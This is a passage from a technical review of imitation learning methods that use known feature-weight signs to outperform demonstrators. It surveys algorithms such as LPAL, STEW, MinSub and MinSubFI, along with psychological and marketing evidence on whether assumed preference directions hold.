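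These tests compare only the algorithms' speed. The demonstrator was optimal, so no learner could beat it, and the algorithms received its exact feature totals instead of estimates from recordings. In the driving tests, where the demonstrators were poor, LPAL was faster than MWAL but learned worse policies. Syed and colleagues recommend LPAL for problems with many states or features, and one of the MWAL variants when the demonstrator may be far from optimal.

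### Larger state spaces

LPAL needs one variable for each state-action pair, which is more than 260,000 variables for the largest grid and infinitely many if the state includes a continuous position. In *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) keep the same objective but search directly over the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network. They use costs instead of rewards and minimise δ, the largest amount by which the learner's cost exceeds the demonstrator's under any cost function in a set C.

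Ho and colleagues use two sets of possible reward weights. One includes weights of either sign, which leads to feature matching. The other, as in MWAL and LPAL, includes only non-negative weights that sum to 1. With this second set, δ can fall below zero, to a minimum of −v*.

Their simpler algorithm, IM-REINFORCE, repeats three steps:

1. It runs the current policy and records what happens.
2. It compares the feature totals with the demonstrator's and finds the cost function in C that makes the learner look worst.
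3. It treats this cost function as the true one and changes the policy's parameters slightly, making actions less likely if they led to high costs later on.

Step 3 uses the standard policy-gradient formula, in which Q(s, a) is the expected future cost of taking action a in state s:

gradient = E[∇ log π(a | s) · Q(s, a)]

Estimates of this gradient are very noisy, so the learner has to take tiny steps. The second algorithm, IM-TRPO, adapts trust region policy optimization, which allows larger steps. For a single known cost function, one can compute an upper bound on the cost of a new policy from recordings of the old one. The bound is an estimate of the new policy's cost plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the two policies. Ho and colleagues observe that the penalty can be the same for every cost function in C. The largest of the bounds is therefore a bound on the worst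 case, and a policy that lowers it also lowers δ. In practice, they replace the penalty with a limit on the average change in the policy.

"Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization" tested the non-negative weights on grids with 64 regions, comparing IM-REINFORCE with LPAL. IM-REINFORCE's policies performed at least 98% as well as LPAL's. On a grid with 65,536 states, IM-REINFORCE took about 4 minutes, while LPAL took 10 on average. However, IM-REINFORCE computed its gradients exactly from a full model of the grid in this test, and the demonstrator was again optimal, so no policy could outperform it.

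All the larger tests used weights that could be positive or negative. In one, the learner moved around a plane with coloured targets, some to catch and some to avoid, and sensed them through up to 102 observation features. The true cost was a weighted sum of effort and contact with each kind of target. With 25 recordings of each demonstrator, IM-TRPO came close to perfect imitation regardless of the number of sensors, while IM-REINFORCE learned much more slowly.

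Ho and colleagues produced demonstrators of varying quality by stopping their training at different points. This would have been a good setting for testing sign constraints, since the signs of the costs were obvious and a learner that knew them might have outperformed the weaker demonstrators. But Ho and colleagues measured only how closely the learner matched the demonstrators.

In another experiment, the learner imitated recordings of people driving on a simulated highway. It received 610 sensor readings and again had no sign constraints. It matched aggressive driving more closely than evasive driving. Its average speed was 148 km/h for aggressive driving, compared with 158 for the person, and 110 km/h for evasive driving, compared with 150.

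Ho and colleagues suggest that much larger sets of cost functions could make exact imitation possible. By the same logic, such sets would remove the freedom that sign constraints give the learner to improve on the demonstrator. The learner can't do so if the set includes a cost function that penalises any departure from the demonstrator's behaviour.

### Tetris with known feature directions

In Tetris, pieces made of four cells fall onto a board, and the player scores by completing rows, which then disappear. The reward is known, but a bad placement may cause trouble only many moves later. Many programs therefore rate placements by a weighted sum of board features, such as the number of holes, which requires finding good weights.

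Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016), in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, found that a player can usually choose well without knowing good feature weights. They attribute this to three conditions that are common in Tetris: simple dominance, cumulative dominance and noncompensation. Simple dominance is Pareto dominance, and checking it requires only the signs of the weights.

Cumulative dominance also needs the order of the weights. Suppose that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_k ≥ 0, and let G_j be the sum of one placement's leads over another on the first j features. The difference in their scores is

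(w₁ − w₂)G₁ + (w₂ − w₃)G₂ + … + w_k G_k

The factors multiplying the G_j are all nonnegative, so the first placement is at least as good whenever every G_j is nonnegative. In the earlier driving example, policy C gains 2 on safety and loses 1 on speed, so neither C nor the demonstrator dominates the other. If safety matters at least as much as speed, C is better for all the remaining weights because the running sums, 2 and 1, are both positive.

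Noncompensation means that the most important feature on which two placements differ outweighs all the less important ones combined, so the player can decide by that feature alone.

Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, combined known signs with a guess about the sizes of the weights. Their regression method, STEW (shrinkage toward equal weights), first reverses features where necessary so that all the weights should be positive. It then minimises

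Σ (observed value − predicted value)² + λ Σ (w_i − w_j)²

The second sum runs over all pairs of features, so a large λ pushes the weights towards each other. The lasso and ridge regression push them towards zero instead.

Lichtenberg and Şimşek work out when equal weights are a better starting point than zero. For k uncorrelated, suitably scaled features with an average true weight of w̄ and noise of variance σ², equal weights have lower squared error than zero weights if k·w̄² exceeds σ². Knowing the signs helps because flipping the features with negative weights stops positive and negative weights from cancelling in the average.

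For Tetris, the learner used eight features on a 10-by-10 board and acted as its own demonstrator. For each possible placement, it played seven simulated games of ten moves each. It then made the placement with the best average result and added it to its data. After each move, it refitted the weights to explain its recent choices.

With STEW, the learner averaged more than 1,000 completed rows per game after three such choices. It needed many more choices to play equally well with non-negative weights alone, with ridge regression or without any regularisation. After 100 choices, the learning method averaged 4,800 rows, using at most 238,000 simulated moves. The method with the best earlier results used 8 million simulated moves in every round.

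Every version, including the one without regularisation, first discarded placements that simple or cumulative dominance ruled out, so the comparison understates how much they all relied on signs. It shows what the penalty adds for a learner that already uses the signs.

The signs came from the weights of a strong existing Tetris program that used the same features, so Lichtenberg and Şimşek had good reason to trust the signs. It is less clear whether they would also hold for the best possible play, since Algorta and Şimşek (2019) write in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* that existing programs fall far short of expert players who have no time pressure.

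### Unreliable signs in simulated regressions

Lichtenberg and Şimşek also tested what happens when the signs are unreliable, using simulated data with 20 features. They drew the true weights at random from different ranges. When the weights lay between 2 and 8, STEW predicted best overall, and the lasso with non-negative weights was far behind on small samples. The gap narrowed when the range was 0 to 10.

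They then shifted the range downwards while the constrained methods still assumed positive weights. On average, five of the 20 signs are wrong with weights between −0.5 and 1.5, and ten are wrong with weights between −1 and 1. In the latter case, the non-negative lasso did considerably worse than ordinary lasso and ridge regression, as expected, because it cannot assign negative weights. STEW still did best, and Lichtenberg and Şimşek conclude that it is robust to unreliable signs.

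That conclusion may be too strong. In a related test, the weights followed a normal distribution centered on zero, and STEW again beat ridge regression at every sample size. But ridge regression with the right penalty has the lowest possible expected error in this setting, so STEW's lead must come from the choice of penalties, which Lichtenberg and Şimşek made by cross-validation. They report that ridge regression's error on small samples was almost entirely bias, which suggests that its penalty was too large.

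Their tests on 13 real data sets are more informative, because the assumed signs could be wrong. For one data set, on the rents of 2,053 apartments, the researchers guessed the signs, for example that warm water raises the rent. At every sample size, STEW clearly beat the methods that did not use equal weights. Simple equal weights did even better.

In the comparison across all 13 data sets, they took the signs from a lasso fitted to the full data, including the test observations. STEW beat both the non-negative lasso and the elastic net, a mixture of lasso and ridge regression, on five data sets and performed about equally well on the other eight. When they estimated the signs from the training data alone, STEW had no advantage on average, but it did no worse than the elastic net. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having reliable signs.

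### A driver who slows down near the police

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, programmed two highway drivers that prefer to go fast, except in the right lane for the "lawful" driver and near police cars for the "outlaw" driver. The learner received many basic features, most of them irrelevant.

Their algorithm, FIRL, builds new features by combining basic ones with a logical "and", such as "high speed and a police car nearby". They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's method, with maximum margin planning (MMP), which looks for a linear reward under which the demonstrator's route has a higher value than the alternatives by a margin, and with a version of MMP that constructs extra features, starting from a single feature for the lowest speed. The table shows how often each learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator,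 and its average speed.

| Driver | "Lawful": different actions | "Lawful": average speed | "Outlaw": different actions | "Outlaw": average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 2.410 | 0% | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.314 | 24.2% | 2.376 |
| MMP with extra features, started from speed | 24.1% | 2.410 | 24.8% | 2.538 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 1.068 | 27.2% | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 1.054 | 39.3% | 1.055 |
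| Random | 42.7% | 1.053 | 41.4% | 1.053 |

The third row is a practical example of how a speed total can hide where the car drives fast. The policy learned from the lawful driver matched the demonstrator's average speed exactly, but it sometimes sped in the right lane. The policy learned from the outlaw was faster on average than the outlaw and often sped near police cars, which breaks the outlaw's only rule.

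None of the methods used sign constraints, so the experiment does not directly test those constraints. The failures of MMP and of Abbeel and Ng's method, which both slowed to about the same speed as the random policy, also had another cause. Levine and colleagues attribute MMP's difficulties to the large number of irrelevant features.

Known signs could help here if the designer split speed by context. In supplementary videos for *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011), a driver avoids exceeding speed 2 near police cars, so the designer could treat any excess over speed 2 near a police car as a separate, undesirable feature. FIRL instead tries to find such combinations from the demonstrations.

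## Experiments with human demonstrations

We can't observe the reward behind a person's behaviour, so experiments with people need another way to score the learner. The average of the demonstrations is the obvious baseline because the guarantees so far refer to it, but it can be a weak one because human demonstrations vary a lot in quality.

### Why the average is a weak target

Suppose driving is judged on delay and crash risk, so lower numbers are now better. The best achievable (delay, risk) pairs are those whose product is 4, such as (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1). A skilled demonstrator scores (2.5, 2.5) and a dawdling one scores (8.5, 2.5), for an average of (5.5, 2.5). The maximin policy of the worst-case game scores (4, 1), which beats this average by 1.5 on both measures. However, it is slower than the skilled demonstrator, and worse overall if delay carries more than half of the weight.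 The learner could have chosen (2, 2), which beats both demonstrators on both measures.

If the dawdler's delay were 20 instead of 8.5, the maximin policy would move to about (9.2, 0.4), so the learner would drive more slowly because one demonstrator was worse.

### Dominating each demonstration

In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) compare the learner with each demonstration separately. Ideally, its behaviour should Pareto-dominate all of them. They call a behaviour γ-superhuman if it dominates at least a fraction γ of the demonstrations, with ties on a feature counting in the learner's favour.

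Their Theorem 1 applies the usual guarantee of dominance under non-negative weights to each demonstration separately, so the weights can differ between demonstrations. For example, one driver may be late for work while another has a baby in the back seat, and the same driver's weights may differ from one day to the next. Feature matching and the worst-case game assume a single set of weights for all demonstrations.

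Dominating everyone is often impossible, so Ziebart and colleagues minimise a measure of how far the learner falls short, the subdominance. For feature k it is

subdom_k = max(0, α_k (f_k(learner) − f_k(demonstration)) + 1)

where f_k is the total of cost k over a trajectory. It is zero only if the learner beats the demonstration by a margin of at least 1/α_k. The subdominance for a whole demonstration is either the sum over the features or the largest of them. The 1 in the formula rules out a trivial solution, because without it a slope α_k of zero would make every behaviour look perfect.

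With α = 2 for both costs, the margin is 0.5. The behaviour (2, 2) has zero subdominance for both the skilled driver and the dawdler. The maximin policy (4, 1) also has zero subdominance for the dawdler, but its delay subdominance for the skilled driver is 2 × (4 − 2.5) + 1 = 4. Raising the dawdler's delay to 20 changes none of these numbers.

Theorem 3 connects the measure to the worst-case game. Without the 1, the subdominance summed over the features equals the largest amount by which the learner's cost can exceed the demonstration's when each weight may lie anywhere between 0 and α_k. The adversary gives the full weight α_k to every feature where the learner is worse and zero to the others. For (4, 1) against the skilled driver, that gives 2 × 1.5 = 3. Unlike in the earlier game, the adversary chooses new weights for each demonstration and may set them all to zero, so doing much better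 than a poor driver can't make up for doing worse than a good one.

Their Theorem 4 shows why this is reasonable to minimise. The distance between the demonstration and the learner's behaviour, measured as the sum of their feature differences weighted by α, equals the demonstration's excess cost over the learner plus twice the learner's subdominance. Many imitation methods try to reduce the first part. But if the demonstration is poor, its excess cost should be large, and only the second part is due to the learner's shortcomings.

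### Training and support vectors

Ziebart and colleagues' training method, minimally subdominant inverse optimal control (MinSub), repeats four steps to search for non-negative cost weights w whose optimal trajectory has the lowest average subdominance.

1. It computes the lowest-cost trajectory for the current weights.
2. For each feature, it finds the support vectors. These are the demonstrations that the trajectory does not beat by more than the margin 1/α_k.
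3. It raises α_k for each support vector that the trajectory beats on feature k and lowers α_k for each one that beats the trajectory. A penalty on large slopes keeps the margins from shrinking to nothing.
4. It multiplies w_k by exp(ηα_k) for each support vector, where η is a small step size. Since only the ratios of the weights matter, features with many support vectors gain influence over features with few.

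The term comes from support vector machines, a classification method whose result depends only on the examples near the boundary between two classes. Here, the result depends only on the demonstrations that are hard to beat. Once the learner is near (2, 2), the dawdler's delay has no influence, but his crash risk still matters because it is as low as the skilled driver's.

This leads to a guarantee for new demonstrations. Suppose one removes a single demonstration from the training set and trains again. If it was not a support vector, the learned behaviour stays the same and still dominates it. Only support vectors can therefore cause a failure in this test, and Theorem 6 concludes that, on average over training sets,

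γ ≥ 1 − (number of support vectors)/(number of demonstrations)

With 1,000 demonstrations, of which 100 are support vectors for at least one feature, the learner should dominate at least 90% of new demonstrations, provided that all of them are drawn independently from the same population. This bound applies only to the version that uses the largest subdominance. For the version that uses the sum, the theorem gives a separate bound for each feature, and the chance of beating a demonstration on all features at once may be lower.

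### When demonstrators want different things

Each additional demonstration can only shrink the set of behaviours that dominate all the demonstrations. In their conference slides, Ziebart and colleagues show that this set can become empty. For example, if a fast driver has costs (1.2, 4.2) and a careful one has costs (4.2, 1.2), no achievable behaviour dominates both, because none has both costs at or below 1.2.

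Theorem 8 addresses such a case by allowing the learner to replace each cost with any strictly increasing function of it, which never changes which behaviour dominates which. With unlimited data, minimising the subdominance then finds the behaviour that dominates the largest possible share of demonstrations. The functions have to be increasing because otherwise the learner could transform the costs until any behaviour seemed to dominate every demonstration.

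Transforming the costs can change which behaviour wins in the two-driver example. With the original costs, slopes of 1 and the largest subdominance as the measure, (2, 2) scores 1.8 on average and (1, 4) scores 2.3. The compromise (2, 2) therefore wins, although it dominates neither driver and (1, 4) dominates the fast one. The learner could instead replace risk with a function that is almost flat from 1.2 to 4 and then jumps between 4 and 4.2, and replace delay with one that jumps between 1 and 1.2. Then (1, 4) scores 0 for the fast driver and about 1 for the careful one, an average of about 0.5, while no increasing function can bring the average for (2, 2) below 1.

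In the ideal case, the method counts only how many demonstrators the learner fully satisfies. The size of a shortfall against the careful driver doesn't matter, and a learner that fully satisfies the fast driver ranks above one that comes fairly close to satisfying both. Whether that is desirable depends on the application. Ziebart and colleagues did not test this ideal version, because their experiment used fixed features.

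A learner can also vary its behaviour. Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* that learners that match or exceed the demonstrators only on average do not support qualitatively different demonstrations. The researchers instead compare whole distributions of rewards under a range of reward functions, and pair the learner's trajectories with the demonstrations using optimal transport, a technique for matching two distributions. In the example, a learner that drives (1, 4) half the time and (4, 1) the other half beats each demonstrator with one of its two trajectories. A passenger who shares the careful driver's priorities would still get the fast ride half the time.

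### Moving a cursor to a target

Ziebart and colleagues tested MinSub on human demonstrations because earlier work on demonstrations of mixed quality had relied almost entirely on computer-generated data. Twenty people without motor impairments each did 300 pointing tasks, moving a cursor to a circle with a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels that was at least 200 pixels from the starting point. Software recorded the cursor's position 100 times a second. The researchers split the tasks at random into 200 for training and 100 for testing.

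The six costs were the sums over time of squared position, velocity and acceleration, each measured both along the line to the target and at right angles to it. Position is measured from the target's centre, so a cursor that takes long to arrive builds up a large position cost. Moving fast raises the velocity cost. The method used relative subdominance, which divides each cost difference by the demonstration's cost so that long and short movements have a similar influence on the weights.

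The comparison method was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It applies the Boltzmann model to whole trajectories, so that lower-reward ones are exponentially less likely, and chooses weights that make the model's expected feature values match the demonstrations' average. The learner then follows the highest-reward trajectory under those weights, which can differ greatly from the average person's. A demonstration that is far worse than the model predicts can shift the weights considerably.

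MinSub's trajectories dominated 78% of the test demonstrations, compared with 50% for the maximum-entropy method. The difference came from how the two methods weighted the features. The maximum-entropy method fit its weights partly to how people wobble sideways and accelerate. MinSub gave the sideways costs very little weight, because even small weights were enough to dominate everyone on them, and focused on the trade-off between arriving early and moving slowly.

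To help the maximum-entropy method, Ziebart and colleagues then removed the slowest recordings of each task from the training data. The method's share rose, most steeply when the first few recordings were removed, but reached only 72%. MinSub slowly got worse, because the removed recordings increasingly included support vectors that resembled some of the test data. The maximum-entropy method was ahead once at least 70% of the training recordings were gone. When the researchers also removed the slow recordings from the test data, MinSub stayed ahead at every level of removal.

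This agrees with Theorem 6, which requires the training and test demonstrations to come from the same population. It also means the demonstrations need no cleaning for MinSub as long as the designer wants to outperform people at their actual level. Cleaning is easy for pointing tasks because completion time is a good sign of quality, but Ziebart and colleagues note that more complex tasks rarely offer such a signal.

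They also trained each method on a single task at a time and scored the resulting behaviour with the weights that the same method had learned from all 200 training tasks. On average, MinSub's behaviour was 1.03% worse than the optimum, and the maximum-entropy method's was 3.68% worse. Because the weights came from the method being tested, these figures measure stability and not quality.

### How far the word "superhuman" reaches

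For the 78% of test recordings that the learner's movement dominates, no non-negative weights on the six costs would make the person's movement better than the learner's. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) point out in *Superhuman Fairness* that if dominance is strict, at most a share 1 − γ of the human decisions can themselves be γ-superhuman. By that argument, no more than 22% of the human movements could dominate 78% of the others, and probably far fewer could, because in many pairs neither movement will dominate the other.

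However, the result covers only the costs the designer chose to measure. Three of the six concern sideways movement, on which a computed trajectory that heads straight for the target easily beats a person's. None of the costs measures whether the cursor stops inside the circle, or how large the circle is. A person also has to notice the target and move a hand, while the learner's trajectory is the solution of an optimisation problem. Recording errors add to the people's costs too. Ziebart and colleagues report that deleting sudden cursor jumps and repeated positions at either end of a recording produces a trajectory that dominates the raw one. By their definition, a filter that removes such errors therefore outperforms the person who made the recording.

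The signs are plausible for this task, since few people would want a cursor to take longer or jerk more. But someone who enjoys fast movements has a negative weight on squared velocity, so Theorem 1 does not apply to them. The learner would move more slowly than they do and still count as superhuman.

The training and test sets contain different tasks but the same twenty people, so the experiment measures how well the learner does against those people on new targets. It is weaker evidence about other people.

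*Superhuman Fairness* applies subdominance to classifiers that predict income from census data or whether a defendant will reoffend. The four costs are the error rate and three measures of unequal treatment between groups, such as the difference in how often two groups get a positive decision. The three measures generally can't all be zero, so it is hard to agree on how to weigh the costs against each other. Memarrast and colleagues produced the 50 sets of reference decisions with existing fair classifiers rather than collecting them from people, in some cases after flipping 20% of the labels and group memberships at random.

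| Share of reference decisions dominated | Income, no noise | Income, 20% noise | Reoffending, no noise | Reoffending, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdominance minimisation | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Method that weighs all four costs | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Correction for equal positive rates | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Correction for equal error rates | 0% | 66% | 100% | 88% |

The 96% for beating the reference decisions on all four costs looks slightly too high, because the same experiment gives 94% for one of those costs alone, and a classifier can't beat more decisions on all four than on one of them. On the reoffending data without noise, both simple corrections also reach 100%, so those reference decisions were easy to dominate.

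Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their method's main weakness is its assumption that the human decisions are well-intentioned but noisy attempts at the right trade-off. If they aren't, a classifier could be fairer than all of them by every chosen measure and still not be fair enough. It would also not account for any kind of fairness that the designer left out.

### Acceptable instead of optimal

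People often stop improving once the result is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos, Ziebart and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to reinterpret subdominance. It assumes that a demonstrator has aspirations, each consisting of cost weights, a threshold and a part of the trajectory. A behaviour is acceptable if, for every aspiration, the weighted cost of that part stays below the threshold. For example, a novice might accept a slow, jerky spacecraft landing that doesn't end in a crash.

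The learner never has access to the thresholds, but it doesn't need them because the demonstrator's trajectory presumably met them. If the learner has zero subdominance for that trajectory, its cost is no higher than the demonstrator's under any non-negative weights, so it meets every threshold that applies to the whole trajectory. For thresholds on shorter parts, Shah and colleagues compare excerpts and train on the pair with the largest subdominance, which lets the learner copy a good stretch from a recording that is poor overall.

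Their method, MinSubFI, adjusts a neural network's policy directly, with the subdominance as the penalty in reinforcement learning, instead of learning cost weights and then solving for the best trajectory. Shah and colleagues claim that this produces context-sensitive policies without context-sensitive cost functions. For example, suppose the achievable combinations of delay and risk again have a product of 4, and demonstrators drive at (1.2, 4.2) in dry weather and at (4.2, 1.2) in the rain. With one fixed pair of weights, the learner would pick the same combination in both cases, and no achievable combination dominates both demonstrations. A policy that takes the weather as input can drive at (1, 4) when it's dry and at (4, 1) when it rains, and so dominate the demonstrators each time without a model of how rain changes the weights.

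This works only if the policy observes the weather and the learner compares its wet-weather driving with wet-weather demonstrations. The signs must also stay the same, so a single speed feature would still mislead this learner near schools. The experiments do not test the claim, because each environment has one fixed true reward. Shah and colleagues leave tasks with changing, subjective standards to future work.

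Shah and colleagues ran five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and making three robots run. For each task, they recorded 100 demonstrations from a deliberately mediocre program. The designers specified the costs, such as squared position, speed and tilt for the lander, and the inverse of forward speed for the robots. Shah and colleagues then measured how often the learner dominated a demonstration, divided by how often one demonstration dominated another. A value of 1 means that the learner dominates demonstrations only as often as a randomly chosen demonstration does.

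The version of MinSubFI that practises in the simulator scored above 1 on all five tasks, from 1.03 for the lander to 2.64 for the pole. No competing method did so, and most scored close to 0 on most tasks. But for each of the three running robots, a competing method had the highest score. The table compares some of these scores with the true return, which is the reward the simulator gives.

| Task | Method | Relative acceptability | True return | Demonstrators' return |
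|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Adversarial imitation | 6.40 | 601 | 858 |
| Hopper | MinSubFI | 1.63 | 1,470 | 858 |
| Walker | Behavioural cloning | 8.73 | 526 | 891 |
| Walker | MinSubFI | 1.44 | 1,688 | 891 |
| Lander | MinSubFI, learned costs | 2.24 | −269 | 113 |
| Lander | MinSubFI | 1.03 | 268 | 113 |

Behavioural cloning predicts the demonstrator's next action from the current state, and adversarial imitation trains the learner until a classifier can't distinguish its actions from the demonstrator's. In this table, the methods with the highest acceptability earned less than the demonstrators. One possible reason is that the costs are never negative and add up over time. A run that ends early, because the robot falls or the spacecraft crashes, accumulates less of every cost and may therefore dominate a long, successful run. The learner may have satisfied all the designer's signs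 by failing quickly. A constant in a feature creates the same hazard when the task can end early.

In the "learned costs" version, a small neural network learns three costs from pairs of demonstrations, one acceptable and one not, so the designer writes no features. This version did very well on the walker, with a return of 2,592, but far worse than the demonstrators on the lander.

The only human demonstrations in the study come from the lander. Non-expert players steered it with the joysticks of a game controller, and their returns ranged from −419 to 303. The recordings that Shah and colleagues kept for testing averaged 173. MinSubFI earned 193 when trained in the simulator, while behavioural cloning earned −75 and adversarial imitation −254. MinSubFI clearly beat the other methods, none of which learned to land properly from these players. Its lead over the players' average is only about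 a sixth of the standard deviation of their returns. The other four versions of MinSubFI earned between 6 and −487, so its success with human data depends on details of the training.

### Learners that use rankings

A learner can also outperform its demonstrators if someone ranks the demonstrations. The best-known method of this kind is T-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019. As Shah and colleagues describe it, T-REX cuts ranked demonstrations into excerpts, estimates a reward function that agrees with the ranking, and then optimises that reward beyond the best demonstration. Its 2020 follow-up, D-REX, generates ranked demonstrations automatically. Ziebart and colleagues write that methods like D-REX assume a policy copied from the demonstrations is better than a more random one. Neither method needs to know the sign of any feature, but someone has to provide the ranking or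 trust the assumption that replaces it, and the estimated reward may be wrong outside the range of the demonstrations. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, a T-REX variant with the designer's cost features had the highest return on the hopper (2,657), but on the human lander recordings its return was −310 and that of ordinary T-REX was −569.

More recently, *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses rankings without estimating a reward. The method starts with an existing policy and several people's rankings of its outputs, and shifts probability from one output to another only if everyone ranks the second at least as high. Each ranker then does at least as well as before under any reward that fits their ranking, so the rankers correspond to the features with known signs in Pareto dominance. The method was tested with a simulated robot and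 two artificial rankers who both liked short routes, though only one minded crossing grey areas. It raised the rankers' rewards by 0.62 and 0.44 standard deviations, while a rival method that also learned from preferences raised the first ranker's reward by 1.80 but lowered the second's by 0.22. As with features, the learner gives up some improvements to keep the guarantee, in this case those on which the rankers disagree.

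## Whether people's preferences keep the assumed sign

Simulations with the correct signs built in don't show how often an "obvious" sign holds in practice. Evidence about this comes from psychologists who predicted outcomes using signs fixed in advance, marketing researchers and transport economists who estimated weights from people's choices, and a few user studies with cars and robots. These studies cover very different features, so they don't give an overall failure rate.

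### Predictions that use only the signs

Dawes's 1979 review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, covers attempts to predict an outcome, such as a student's later grades, from several measurements. Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing the measurements and knowing which direction of each predicts a better outcome, but bad at combining them.

Dawes and Corrigan tested this in 1974 on five datasets. They fixed the sign of each measurement's weight in advance and drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each dataset. They also tried equal weights, after putting all the measurements on a common scale. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes.

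| Outcome | Cases and measurements | Experts' own judgement | Right signs, random sizes | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 90 students, 10 variables | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | The same 90 students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
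| Later ratings by teachers | 111 students, 3 variables | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 3 variables | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Random weights with fixed signs did at least as well as the experts every time, and equal weights always did better than the experts. Regression beat equal weights only for the patients, where there were 78 cases per measurement. Dawes estimates that regression starts to do better at about 15 to 20 cases per measurement.

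Equal weights did about as well on real data as the earlier geometric calculation suggests. That calculation gave them an average cosine of 0.82 with the true weights for ten features and 0.87 for three. If the measurements are uncorrelated, this cosine equals the correlation that equal weights achieve divided by the best possible correlation. In the table, that ratio is 0.87 for the grades, 0.89 for the teachers' ratings and 0.74 for the patients. Real measurements are correlated, so the agreement may be partly luck.

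The ellipses test the linear assumption because their value is monotone but not linear in size, eccentricity and greyness. The experimenters computed it by multiplying the three features in pairs and adding the products. Equal weights still reached 0.97.

Dawes explains the success of crude weights by a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally scaled, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. He adds that this holds as long as the measurements are not negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the two sums falls to 0.50, and at −0.8 it is zero. So equal weights are least reliable for conflicting features such as speed and safety, where learning the trade-off matters most.

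The same review describes a case where people disagreed about the weights but could apparently accept the signs. In 1974, Denver's police wanted a new bullet, and opponents argued that it would cause much worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on stopping an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Nobody could agree on the weights, so they used equal ones. The winning bullet was better at stopping attackers than the police's existing one and less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. Only eight bullets were not dominated by another, so any weights with the right signs would have picked one of those eight, but the signs alone could not have determined which.

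Most of the outcomes Dawes predicted are facts about the future, not preferences. Test scores can predict grades whether or not anyone cares about grades, while a sign constraint on a reward is a claim about what a person wants. His closest example to a preference is marital happiness, which he predicted by subtracting how often couples fought from how often they made love. Among 27 people in Oregon, this difference correlated 0.40 with their own ratings of their happiness, although neither frequency alone was a significant predictor. A replication with 28 couples in Texas found a correlation of 0.81, perhaps because those couples rated their happiness after keeping count.

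### Order constraints in product surveys

Marketing researchers estimate preferences more directly with conjoint analysis. They show people descriptions of products that differ in price, quality and other attributes, and use the responses to estimate a number, called a part-worth, for each level of each attribute. A natural constraint is that a lower price never has a smaller part-worth than a higher one. This makes preferences monotonic in price without assuming that each extra dollar lowers the part-worth by the same amount.

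Such constraints improve predictions when the survey has not already revealed the order in which people prefer an attribute's levels. *Improving Predictive Power of Conjoint Analysis by Constrained Parameter Estimation* (1983) compares two kinds of survey. In full-profile surveys, people judge complete products, and the constraints made predictions of their first choice significantly better. In trade-off surveys, people fill in tables that cross the levels of two attributes, and the constraints had little effect. Only one attribute changes within a row of such a table, so people's answers already show which level they prefer. *Incorporating Prior Knowledge into the Analysis of Conjoint Studies* builds the order into a Bayesian estimate and reports that this gives more plausible part-worths and better predictions.

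But better predictions do not prove that the assumed order is right for everyone. Suppose an analyst has few answers from a person, so the estimate of a weight has a standard error of 1. The analyst assumes the weight cannot be negative and replaces any negative estimate with zero. If the true weight is −0.5, the assumption is wrong, yet it reduces the average squared error from 1 to 0.66 because the reduction in noise outweighs the added bias. The constraint increases the error only when the true weight is more than 0.84 standard errors below zero. As the person gives more answers, the standard error shrinks, and the same wrong assumption eventually makes the estimate worse.

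The usual Bayesian way to impose a constraint makes such a mistake permanent. SAS's manual *The MCMC Procedure* includes an example that estimates how people rank vehicles by engine size, price and equipment. The prior gives zero probability to weights that put the three price levels out of order or make a counterbalanced engine undesirable. The estimates can never leave the permitted region, no matter how many people prefer the more expensive vehicle.

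Sawtooth Software's *Using Constraints in CVA/HB* notes that conjoint estimates sometimes come out in the wrong order even for attributes on which almost everyone should agree. Because the software applies the same constraints to all respondents, the paper recommends them only where the order is unambiguous, as with quality, speed and price.

### Travel time as a cost or a pleasure

Mokhtarian and Salomon (2001) argue in *How Derived is the Demand for Travel?* that people sometimes travel for its own sake, contrary to transport economists' long-held assumption that people want to spend less time travelling. They sent a 14-page questionnaire to about 8,000 people in three San Francisco Bay Area communities and analysed some 1,900 replies. Among other things, they asked how people felt about travelling itself, apart from what they did at the destination.

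For short trips, 13% of respondents disliked travelling, 55% were neutral and 32% liked it. For trips of more than 100 miles, 11% disliked it and 63% liked it. Between 15% and 25% liked travelling even for grocery shopping and driving others around, which most people would call chores.

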